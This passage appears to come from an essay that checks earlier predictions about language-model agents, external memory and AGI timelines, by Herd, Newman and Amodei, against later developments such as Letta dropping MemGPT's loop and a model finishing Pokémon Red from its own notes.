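Herd predicted that builders would combine language models with tools, memory and loops, and that this might become the standard route to AGI. The first prediction has largely come true, since agents of this kind are now an ordinary way to use the strongest models. But he expected external scripts to direct the model's thinking, with separate calls to detect loops and choose strategies. Training has since built much of that into the larger models, which he had named as a possible rival to his design, and this is why Letta could drop MemGPT's original loop.

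Newman forecast that human-level AI was "one or more breakthroughs" away because of memory. He was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about how much a model could do with external memory. Opus 5.5 finished *Pokémon Red* by revising its own notes across a run far too long for its context window. Whether he was wrong about AGI depends on the definition. Amodei said in February 2026 that AGI hadn't arrived, and under criteria as strict as those of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model with frozen weights would still score zero for storing memories.

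In 2023, Amodei told Patel that he expected systems within three years that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he was disappointed because he had assumed that such a system could also automate large parts of office work. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is about 12,000 tokens. That is too long for the standard GPT-4's context window, but it fits easily into any current model's window, so a model can pass Amodei's test without remembering anything from the day before.
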